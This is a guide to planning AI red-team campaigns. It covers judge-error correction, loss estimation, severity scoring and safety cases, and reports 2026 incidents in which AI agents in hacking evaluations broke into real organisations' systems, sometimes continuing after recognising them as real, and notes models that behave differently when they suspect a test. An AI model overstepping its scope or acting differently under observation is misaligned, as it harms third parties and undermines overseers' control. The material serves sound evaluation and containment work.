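A campaign has gone on too long if the testers keep producing successful attacks but the engineers have nothing new to repair. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts the distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time, and also measures how many kinds of threat the findings cover and how much they differ from known attacks. If the streaming service's testers found six new weaknesses in the first week and none in the second, while the number of leaks kept rising, they should have changed their approach several days earlier.

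The planner should also look for effort that could no longer affect the result. Examples are thousands of attempts with a type of template that has almost never worked, or further attempts to extract plot lines after the head of product has postponed the launch and the engineers have started rebuilding the filter. A growing pile of unchecked transcripts is another reason to pause the attacks, because until somebody has read them, the testers can't tell which weaknesses they have already found.

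## Turning test results into a risk estimate

Suppose the streaming service's testers report that an attack on the assistant worked in 20% of attempts. To act on that figure, the head of product needs to know roughly what the attack would cost the service. The planner has to correct the 20% for the judge's mistakes, then estimate how many people would try the attack, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

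### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can count a failed attempt as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). Both mistakes affect the observed rate:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this equation to show that the raw rate is biased unless the judge is perfect. Solving it for the true rate gives

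true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

FAR.AI's judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. Correcting for those errors changes an observed attack success rate of 20% to 0.177 / 0.741, or about 24%. The corrected rate is higher because the judge missed more successes than it added in false positives. The same correction makes an observed rate of 2% slightly negative, which is impossible. The judge would flag 2.3% of replies even if the attack never worked, so the planner can't tell an observed rate of 2% from zero.

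The error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates them from a human-labelled sample and includes their uncertainty in the final confidence interval. Suppose the streaming service made 1,000 attempts, and its staff labelled a separate sample of 100 real successes and 200 failures. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 24% runs from 19% to 29%. For the observed 2%, it runs from zero to nearly 3%.

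At such low rates, it is easier for a person to read every reply the judge flagged, since 2% of 1,000 is only 20 replies. If five are real leaks, the confirmed rate is 0.5%. Dividing by 0.764 to allow for the leaks the judge missed gives about 0.7%.

A judge's error rates on one sample may not apply to another. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the successes in biology, so correcting for its errors there would raise the same observed 20% to more than 27%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a classifier built for judging flagged too many replies, while general language models missed too many, and by unpredictable amounts. The paper recommends measuring a judge's errors on a hand-labelled part of the same data, so the streaming service should label some of its own transcripts rather than use FAR.AI's figures.

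As a shortcut for judges that flag too much, the paper also suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes). This corrects for false positives but not for missed successes. With FAR.AI's judge, it would lower the reported 20% to about 18%, although the true rate is 24%.

False positives distort results most when testers count an attack as successful if any of many attempts succeeds. If an assistant never leaks anything, a judge with a 2.3% false-positive rate will still flag at least one of 50 replies about 69% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which repeated sampling looked like the best attack before correcting for judge errors and was the worst afterward. The paper advises collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the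 first. For the streaming service, a person should confirm at least one leak of each plot secret before testers count that secret as leaked.

### From a success rate to a loss

The planner can now build a chain from the corrected rate to the expected loss:

expected loss = people who try × share who persist × chance of success × chance that success leads to harm × size of the harm − loss that would have happened anyway.

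In this example, each attempt was a full session in which a language model played a fan who had an evening to keep trying, so the 24% is the chance that a persistent fan gets an ending. If an attempt were a single message, the planner would first need the success rate over all the messages a fan would send.

The table shows invented figures for several hundred series over one year. The planner is 80% sure that each range contains the right value. The second-to-last row is used to subtract leaks of endings that would have leaked from somewhere else anyway, because those leaks add no loss.

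| Term | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans who try to get an ending | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Share who persist for an evening | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a persistent fan succeeds | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| Chance that the fan posts the ending and it spreads | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of leaks that would not have happened anyway | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Loss from each leak | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

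The central figures give 2.4 widely shared leaks a year, of which 1.8 would not have happened without the assistant. The expected loss from those 1.8 leaks is $90,000. Combining the ranges with the formula from the cost section gives an 80% range of about $6,000 to $1.2 million.

The chance that a fan posts the ending and it spreads accounts for 78% of the uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms in the formula. The red team's success rate accounts for less than 1%, so another thousand attempts would hardly change the range. If the service searched fan forums for past leaks and narrowed the posting estimate to between 0.16% and 1.6%, the range would shrink to about $16,000 to $470,000.

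However, the range for the success rate covers only chance and the judge's errors, not the possibility that the language model was a poor stand-in for a fan. If real fans succeed only 5% of the time, the estimate is nearly five times too high, and running more automated sessions won't reveal the mistake.

The best term to change can also be one that contributes little to the uncertainty. A filter that halves the success rate halves the expected loss, whatever the other figures are. The service can therefore compare two filters with some confidence even if it knows the total loss only to within a factor of a hundred or more. The comparison is less reliable if the terms affect each other. For instance, once a working message appears on a forum, more fans will try it and more of them will succeed.

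It is easy to forget to account for the loss that would have happened without the AI system. A company with no records from which to estimate that loss can use a comparison group without access to the system, as RAND did.

The chain gives an average for one system, which can hide a weakness shared by many systems. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts from a similar product of the probability of a harmful action by an AI agent, its severity, and how far the damage spreads. It then considers many agents built on the same model. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the companies share a model. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If one flaw in a shared model causes them all, there is a 1% chance of 100 failures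 at once. A regulator or insurer who only adds up separate estimates would miss this risk. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the Federal Reserve, stress that their parameters are only illustrative.

### Scoring severity

Building a chain for every finding takes too long, so most teams use a severity score to decide what to fix first. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The Japanese guide's sum of feasibility and impact is a simple version. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people like these grids because they are simple, have traffic-light colours and seem to work without much data.

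According to the same paper, the researcher Anthony Cox has shown that a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, suppose a grid has one band for likelihoods of 1% to 10% and another for anything higher, and that losses of $100,000 to $1 million count as high impact. Leak A has a 9% chance of costing $900,000, and leak B has an 11% chance of costing $110,000. Leak B gets the higher rating, although the expected loss from leak A is nearly seven times as large ($81,000 against $12,100).

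Two risks in the same cell of this grid can also differ a hundredfold, from $1,000 to $100,000. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, a common pattern in AI misuse.

Some of the problems with risk matrices come from the people who fill them in. JPT's *Risk management*, which examines 30 petroleum-industry papers that promote risk matrices, lists centring bias, a preference for the middle categories, among their known flaws. A matrix can still help a team decide which of a hundred findings to look at today, provided nobody uses it to decide how much to spend.

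Security engineers often rate flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how badly it affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This suits an attack that makes an AI agent steal files better than it suits a jailbreak, because harmful text can injure someone without damaging the system that produced it. The basic score also doesn't reflect how often an attack works. A team that adapts the scoring to AI should therefore report the success rate and the harm to outsiders alongside the score. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by capability, breadth and ease of use, which covers part of what the score omits.

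Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, scores the request and the response separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders rate how harmful the request is before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply would make the request look malicious and a harmless one would make it look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while someone who gets working code only has to choose a target.

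The two scores place the finding in one of three classes, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). If a model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't avoid a high score by asking for a tool in three harmless-looking pieces. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

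This method is good for testing whether a model can tell attackers from defenders, but it is a weaker measure of harm. If an attacker leaves out the target's name, the finding drops from critical to medium, even though the scanner is just as useful to her. A planner estimating losses should therefore use the response score and treat the request score as evidence about the model's judgement.

The streaming service would also need to adapt the method for accidental spoilers. Telling a viewer the ending is fine if she asked for it, but it ruins the series for her if she only asked about an actor's other shows.

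### A safety case for safeguards

A severity score describes one finding, but a developer deciding on a release needs an argument about the whole system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. If a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. If the model has the capability, the developer must show that safeguards stop attackers from using it. Red-team results provide evidence on whether those safeguards work.

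*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of the second form. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has less than $30,000, and a project counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely routes to harm. Each red teamer then tries to get the assistant to answer them, while the developer records how many requests succeed over time. Banning red teamers would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever one would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

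The next step converts hours into risk. In the paper's notation,

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting a time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience.

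The safeguards enter through *p*. Suppose a novice would need a time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests without safeguards, and an extra time *E*(*r*) to get past them. Then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q*).

In other words, safeguards don't change what the attacker can eventually achieve, but they make her wait longer for it, and some attackers give up. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. (The printed equation for that risk uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, which contradicts the paper's own definitions and is probably a slip.)

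The table gives a simplified example with invented numbers. An attacker has a 10% chance of success if she spends the time needed and no chance if she stops earlier. There are 20 attempts a year.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 120 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Attackers willing to spend it | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

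The assistant adds 0.7 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The safeguards, which the red team found add 60 days to an attacker's work, therefore prevent six-sevenths of the added risk. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers no longer need those extra 60 days, and the risk rises back towards the figure in the middle column.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release and repair any dangerous weakness within a month. They simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and found that, with their example figures, the risk took about three months to pass the developer's limit, because an attack takes a novice a long time. The argument would fail for a harm that someone could cause in an afternoon with a few answers from the system.

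The safety case is a tree of claims, all of which must hold. The harmful requests must represent what attackers would ask. The red teamers must be more capable than the novices, and must have equal resources and a good reason to try hard. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use.

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although more people might try if an AI assistant could help them. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

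A long chain of claims also makes high confidence hard to reach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the top claim can be nearly certain only if every claim beneath it is even more certain. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each would need about 99.5%. These figures are rough because real claims are rarely independent.

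In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technology with well-understood hazards. A safety case can't rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so a tidy argument about a new AI system may create false confidence. This objection applies more to a claim that a whole system is safe than to the safeguards argument above, which concerns one known route to harm.

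### What the experts disagreed on

The largest published attempt to quantify the risk of AI misuse covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The paper estimates these factors first without AI, then with AI at different levels of ability.

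Nine security experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A computer simulation drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

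The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities are capped at 100%. Disagreement about quantities grew as the experts considered more capable AI. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, possibly because they overlooked that figure.

For the other eight risk models, the researchers used a language model playing five experts, because so few people know both AI and security. On the ransomware risk model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results for the other eight risk models may therefore be too low, and agreement between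 the simulated experts is weak evidence that those results are right.

Unlike in the spoiler example, no single factor dominated the uncertainty in these models, so a planner shouldn't assume in advance which factor matters most. The models also leave out safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get full use of the AI, given that determined ones could still jailbreak leading models in 2025. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A red-team result could be used to estimate that chance.

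### Numbers or thresholds

Supporters of numerical estimates point to older industries such as aviation, where US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. People can also find out that a numerical forecast was wrong, which they cannot do with a forecast that risk will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, someone can go back and look for the mistake.

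*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise favours testable limits linked to measurable probabilities. Most AI companies currently use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards when a model can do a certain dangerous task. But passing a threshold doesn't show how likely harm is or whether the added safeguards are enough.

The opposing view is that the inputs are too poor. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a precise figure can hide its uncertainty, especially when managers use it to compare very different risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for advanced AI, people can't list all the harmful events that might happen, let alone give each a probability. Even Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as ranking which defences to strengthen first.

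Some developers also doubt that thresholds can be numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that considers a fixed set of metrics impossible with current tests and relies on expert discussion. The reviewers gave this developer 0% for numerical thresholds and said it should publish the tests and limits it uses now, even if the limits are cautious and will change. That seems right, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the developer changed a limit after seeing the result.

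*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. The calculation starts from worldwide harm of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is proportional to that starting figure, so the uncertainty in that figure alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

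Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, against which defenders can use AI too. If better defences cut that part by 75%, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. All these figures are far above the paper's reference point of $1 billion, so its conclusion about public access doesn't depend on the exact total, though it does rely on values for attack volume and success that Anterola and colleagues chose by judgement. Their conclusion about restricted access is more fragile because it can change with the starting figure. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to give any number.

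Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using up to 100 million tokens. This threshold doesn't use the dollar estimate. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the standard method they name, however, a single success always meets that condition, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten trials in a row, which would leave the threshold untriggered, so they rightly want the number of trials fixed in advance.

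The law doesn't settle the dispute, because the EU's Code of Practice allows a risk estimate in words or numbers, presented as a score, a grid, a probability distribution or another suitable format.

A planner can check whether the decision would change anywhere within the range of the estimate. Suppose a new filter would halve the success rate of the attack on the streaming service's assistant, saving between about $3,000 and $600,000 a year. If the filter costs $2,000 a year, the service should buy it, even though nobody knows the true loss. If it costs $40,000, buying it is narrowly worthwhile at the central estimate, but not across much of the range. The service could then collect better evidence about how often fans post endings.

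If the service has no time for that before the launch, it can use the threshold it agreed on earlier and postpone if more than two of 50 plot lines leak. Choosing two rather than ten still means guessing how much damage the leaks would do, so the planner should record the reason for the number before testing begins.

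## Risks of the test itself and contingency plans

The loss estimates in the previous section cover harm from the assistant once viewers use it, but a red-team campaign can itself do harm. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. A planner therefore has to limit what the test can damage and decide in advance who will do what if the limits fail.

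### Whom a test can harm

The test most obviously puts the system's users at risk. Attacks can slow a live service down, and if the streaming service's assistant can issue refunds, a successful attack transfers real money. Heavy automated use can also bring down supporting software. In July 2026, agents in an evaluation made one of OpenAI's internal services unavailable, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

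The owners of other systems the test can reach are in a worse position than users, because they don't know about the test and never agreed to it. They may mistake it for a crime and spend days investigating.

Reviewing disturbing material can also harm testers. Ofcom's interviewee put the saturation point for reviewing content at 20 hours, so a campaign with 100 hours of such material needs at least five reviewers, or long breaks. The planner can reduce testers' exposure by blurring images, playing video without sound, and having a model sort the replies so that people read only those that need a verdict. Testers should also be free to refuse a topic without giving a reason.

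The public is at risk if a working attack or a dangerous reply leaks. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A test's full log contains the exact messages that worked, so it would be more useful to such a group than the final report. Testers should keep the log in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and set a date for deleting dangerous replies that nobody needs as evidence.

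### Permission and the law

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and good intentions are not always a defence. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised.

The permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two penetration testers to try breaking into courthouses. Deputies in one county arrested them even though they carried a letter of authorisation, and the sheriff argued that the state had no right to permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The streaming service could make a similar mistake, because it can permit attacks on its own filter but not on the servers of the company that supplies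 its language model. The planner should get each owner's written consent or leave that owner's systems out of the test.

The rules of engagement define what testers are permitted to do. They should list the systems and accounts in scope by exact name and put everything else off limits. They should also state the hours of testing, forbidden actions (such as deleting data or contacting real customers), and how testers should handle any personal data they find. Someone with the power to stop the test should be available by telephone at any hour.

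Researchers who haven't been hired to test a system can sometimes rely on a *safe harbour*, a company's public promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. The promise binds only that company, so if a test reaches another company's systems, the other company can still sue. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits.

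AI Frontiers points out that testing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that the security programmes offering safe harbour often exclude jailbreaks. Even a commissioned team should ask for a clause that protects its accounts, since an automatic ban could stop the evaluation halfway through.

It is less clear how these laws apply when an AI agent goes outside the agreed scope without anyone intending it. But a company can still be investigated for something it didn't intend, as OpenAI has been.

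### The 2026 escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic were both measuring how well their models could hack. They had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because these would have hidden the models' full ability.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and were looking for the answers to its problems. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own systems,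 where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over a supporting service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

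According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, after another alarm.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all involving test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Both companies wrongly believed the environments were sealed, and the models were told the same in their instructions.

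- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target. It obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model's reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated.
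- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months, as the office of US Rep. Casar points out in a letter to Anthropic. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Other organisations had similar accidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, and that Meta disclosed one case. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

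| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Discovery | 20 July | 23 to 24 July |
| End of the tests | 19 to 20 July | 23 July |
| Warning to those affected | 20 July | 27 July |
| Public announcement | 21 July | 30 July |

### What the escapes cost

The immediate damage was limited, though Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. The disruption at OpenAI lasted for months. The company shut down the research model and its derivatives, and accepted slower research while it tightened its infrastructure. It later delayed the release of a new model and paused training of its most advanced ones. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

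By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI had also found that agents sent training and test data to outside services, and was removing users' images from hosting sites. A test can therefore harm people whose data is in the test material, even if the agent never touches their accounts.

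Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it added new protections, and paused the riskier parts of its model training for several weeks.

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews account. It asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

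Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a laboratory test that accidentally reaches real companies, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which category such a test falls into. A planner shouldn't rely on the exemption, because it gives no protection under other laws, such as those on hacking and personal data.

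### Keeping the test contained

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concludes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. The testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. During the real test, an automatic monitor should watch every run, end any that leaves the agreed scope, and alert a person.

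The wording of the agent's instructions also affects the risk. If they say "You do not have internet access" and this is false, the model may treat any real system it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the agent has been given access by mistake.

Testers should also confirm that each task is possible. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching the invented target and then looked for another. The planner can give invented targets web addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that no target shares an address with a real company.

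Large campaigns make rare incidents likely. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a campaign of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of at least one incident, and a campaign of 50,000 would have an 88% chance. The rate for another campaign could be very different, because four of the six runs came from the same faulty evaluation.

Reviewing only a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor way to catch these accidents. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If six runs went wrong, a random 10% sample has a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample has a 6% chance.

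OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the system may do less well on the next one. A planner also cannot count on the model to behave well if the isolation fails. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

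The streaming service's assistant needs much simpler precautions because it has no hacking tools. The isolated copy described in the first section would prevent most accidents, as long as its refund system is a dummy and its only outgoing connection is to the language model.

### Warning third parties

An agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. The government said the agent reached no personal information, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the incident.

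An early warning may contain mistakes. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a result of how its models pursue hard tasks. But Hugging Face didn't need that explanation to protect itself, because an organisation can start replacing stolen passwords once it knows when the intrusion happened and which accounts it affected.

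The planner should prepare a short warning to send as soon as harm to an outsider looks plausible, and leave the full explanation for later. When OpenAI told Hugging Face which login details it had found, Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. The exchange helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

Finding the right person can also take days. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations six days after it identified the incidents. The planner can list contacts in advance for every system near the test, including the hosting companies. If there are many victims, it is sensible to start as OpenAI did, with cases where the models may have got past security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed someone's website.

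### A small control team

Banks already have a procedure for running realistic attacks on systems that must not fail. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) explains how hired attackers should test a bank's live systems, using current intelligence about the criminals and states that might target the bank. EU law now requires the most important financial firms to be tested this way, normally at least every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

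Only a small *control team* inside the bank knows about the test, so the response of the staff who defend the bank's systems shows how they would handle a real intruder. The control team manages the risks, gets regular reports from the testers and can suspend the attack. If the defenders are about to call the police or shut down a payment system, the control team can find out whether the intruder is a tester and, if so, step in.

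The control team also gives testers help, called *leg-ups*, when they are stuck. For instance, testers who can't get into the bank's network might receive an employee's login and spend the remaining weeks on an assumed-breach test, as described earlier. The test plan sets out possible leg-ups in advance.

The streaming service could form a control team from the head of product, the privacy officer and an engineer who can switch off the assistant. If the testers haven't beaten the filter by the fifth day, they get its rules, and if they are still stuck on the eighth, the engineer turns the filter off. Fixed dates stop the testers from asking for help too early or struggling for too long. The report should list any leaks after the testers receive this help separately, because the agreed threshold of two plot lines applies to a viewer with an ordinary account.

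A control team also needs rules for stopping a test. The staff who responded to OpenAI's alarm in June knew the activity came from an evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, warn outsiders or approve a restart.

### Contingency plans

The contingency plan should define each trigger clearly enough that two people would agree on whether it has occurred. Each problem also needs one person responsible for it and a fallback in case the response fails.

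OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alarms is a good model. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm. Such a strict rule makes sense when a pause is cheap compared with the possible harm. If a pause costs *c* and would avert a loss of *L* when the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real alarm is above

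*c* / *L*.

If stopping the streaming service's campaign for half a day costs $500 and a leak would cost $50,000, the testers should pause for any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being real.

#### A severe finding in the middle of the test

Suppose that on the third day, a tester finds a short message that gets any ending out of the assistant. She should tell the engineers that day and, if the rules of engagement allow it, check whether the message works on the live service. If it does, the engineers can remove unaired plots from the live database while they repair the filter. They should leave the test copy unchanged so that later results can be compared with earlier ones. The other tester can continue with unrelated attacks.

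#### Harm outside the agreed scope

If a test contacts a system that isn't on the agreed list, every automated run should stop, since the same fault may affect the others. The testers save the logs and the control team warns the system's owner. If the owner doesn't respond, the hosting company or a national computer emergency response team may be able to pass on the warning. If personal data has been breached, EU law normally gives the company 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator. Someone who didn't make the repair should approve the restart, because people tend to trust their own repairs.

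#### A changed model or lost access

A supplier may update the model during the campaign without telling the testers. The testers can check for this by sending the same control attack 40 times each morning. If the attack usually works half the time, a difference of more than about 22 percentage points between two days is probably not chance. Detecting a change half that size would take about four times as many tries. After a change, the testers should rerun a sample of earlier attacks and report results for the two versions separately.

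Testers can also lose access altogether. The US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. The contract should extend the end date by the length of any interruption, and testers can run the most important scenarios first in case access never returns.

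#### Signs that the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the system look safer than it is. A model may also treat real systems as simulated and attack them, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

Testers can search the model's replies, and its written reasoning if they have access to it, for mentions of a test. Suppose 30% of transcripts mention one, and attacks succeed in 4% of those and 20% of the rest. The overall success rate of about 15% may then understate the danger to real users, because the model may refuse more often when it recognises a test. But the gap may have another cause, since crude attacks are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse.

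To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, testers can send pairs of attacks that differ only in a detail that suggests one, such as an obviously invented name. Anthropic is studying its incidents in a similar way, by rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment. If the testers can't remove the telltale details, they should report both rates. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so a search that finds no mentions isn't proof that it didn't.

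Explicit limits on what the agent may do help contain a test, but they can make it less realistic because the agent can more easily recognise that it is being tested. The limits should stay if the agent could reach other people's systems.

#### An unreliable judge

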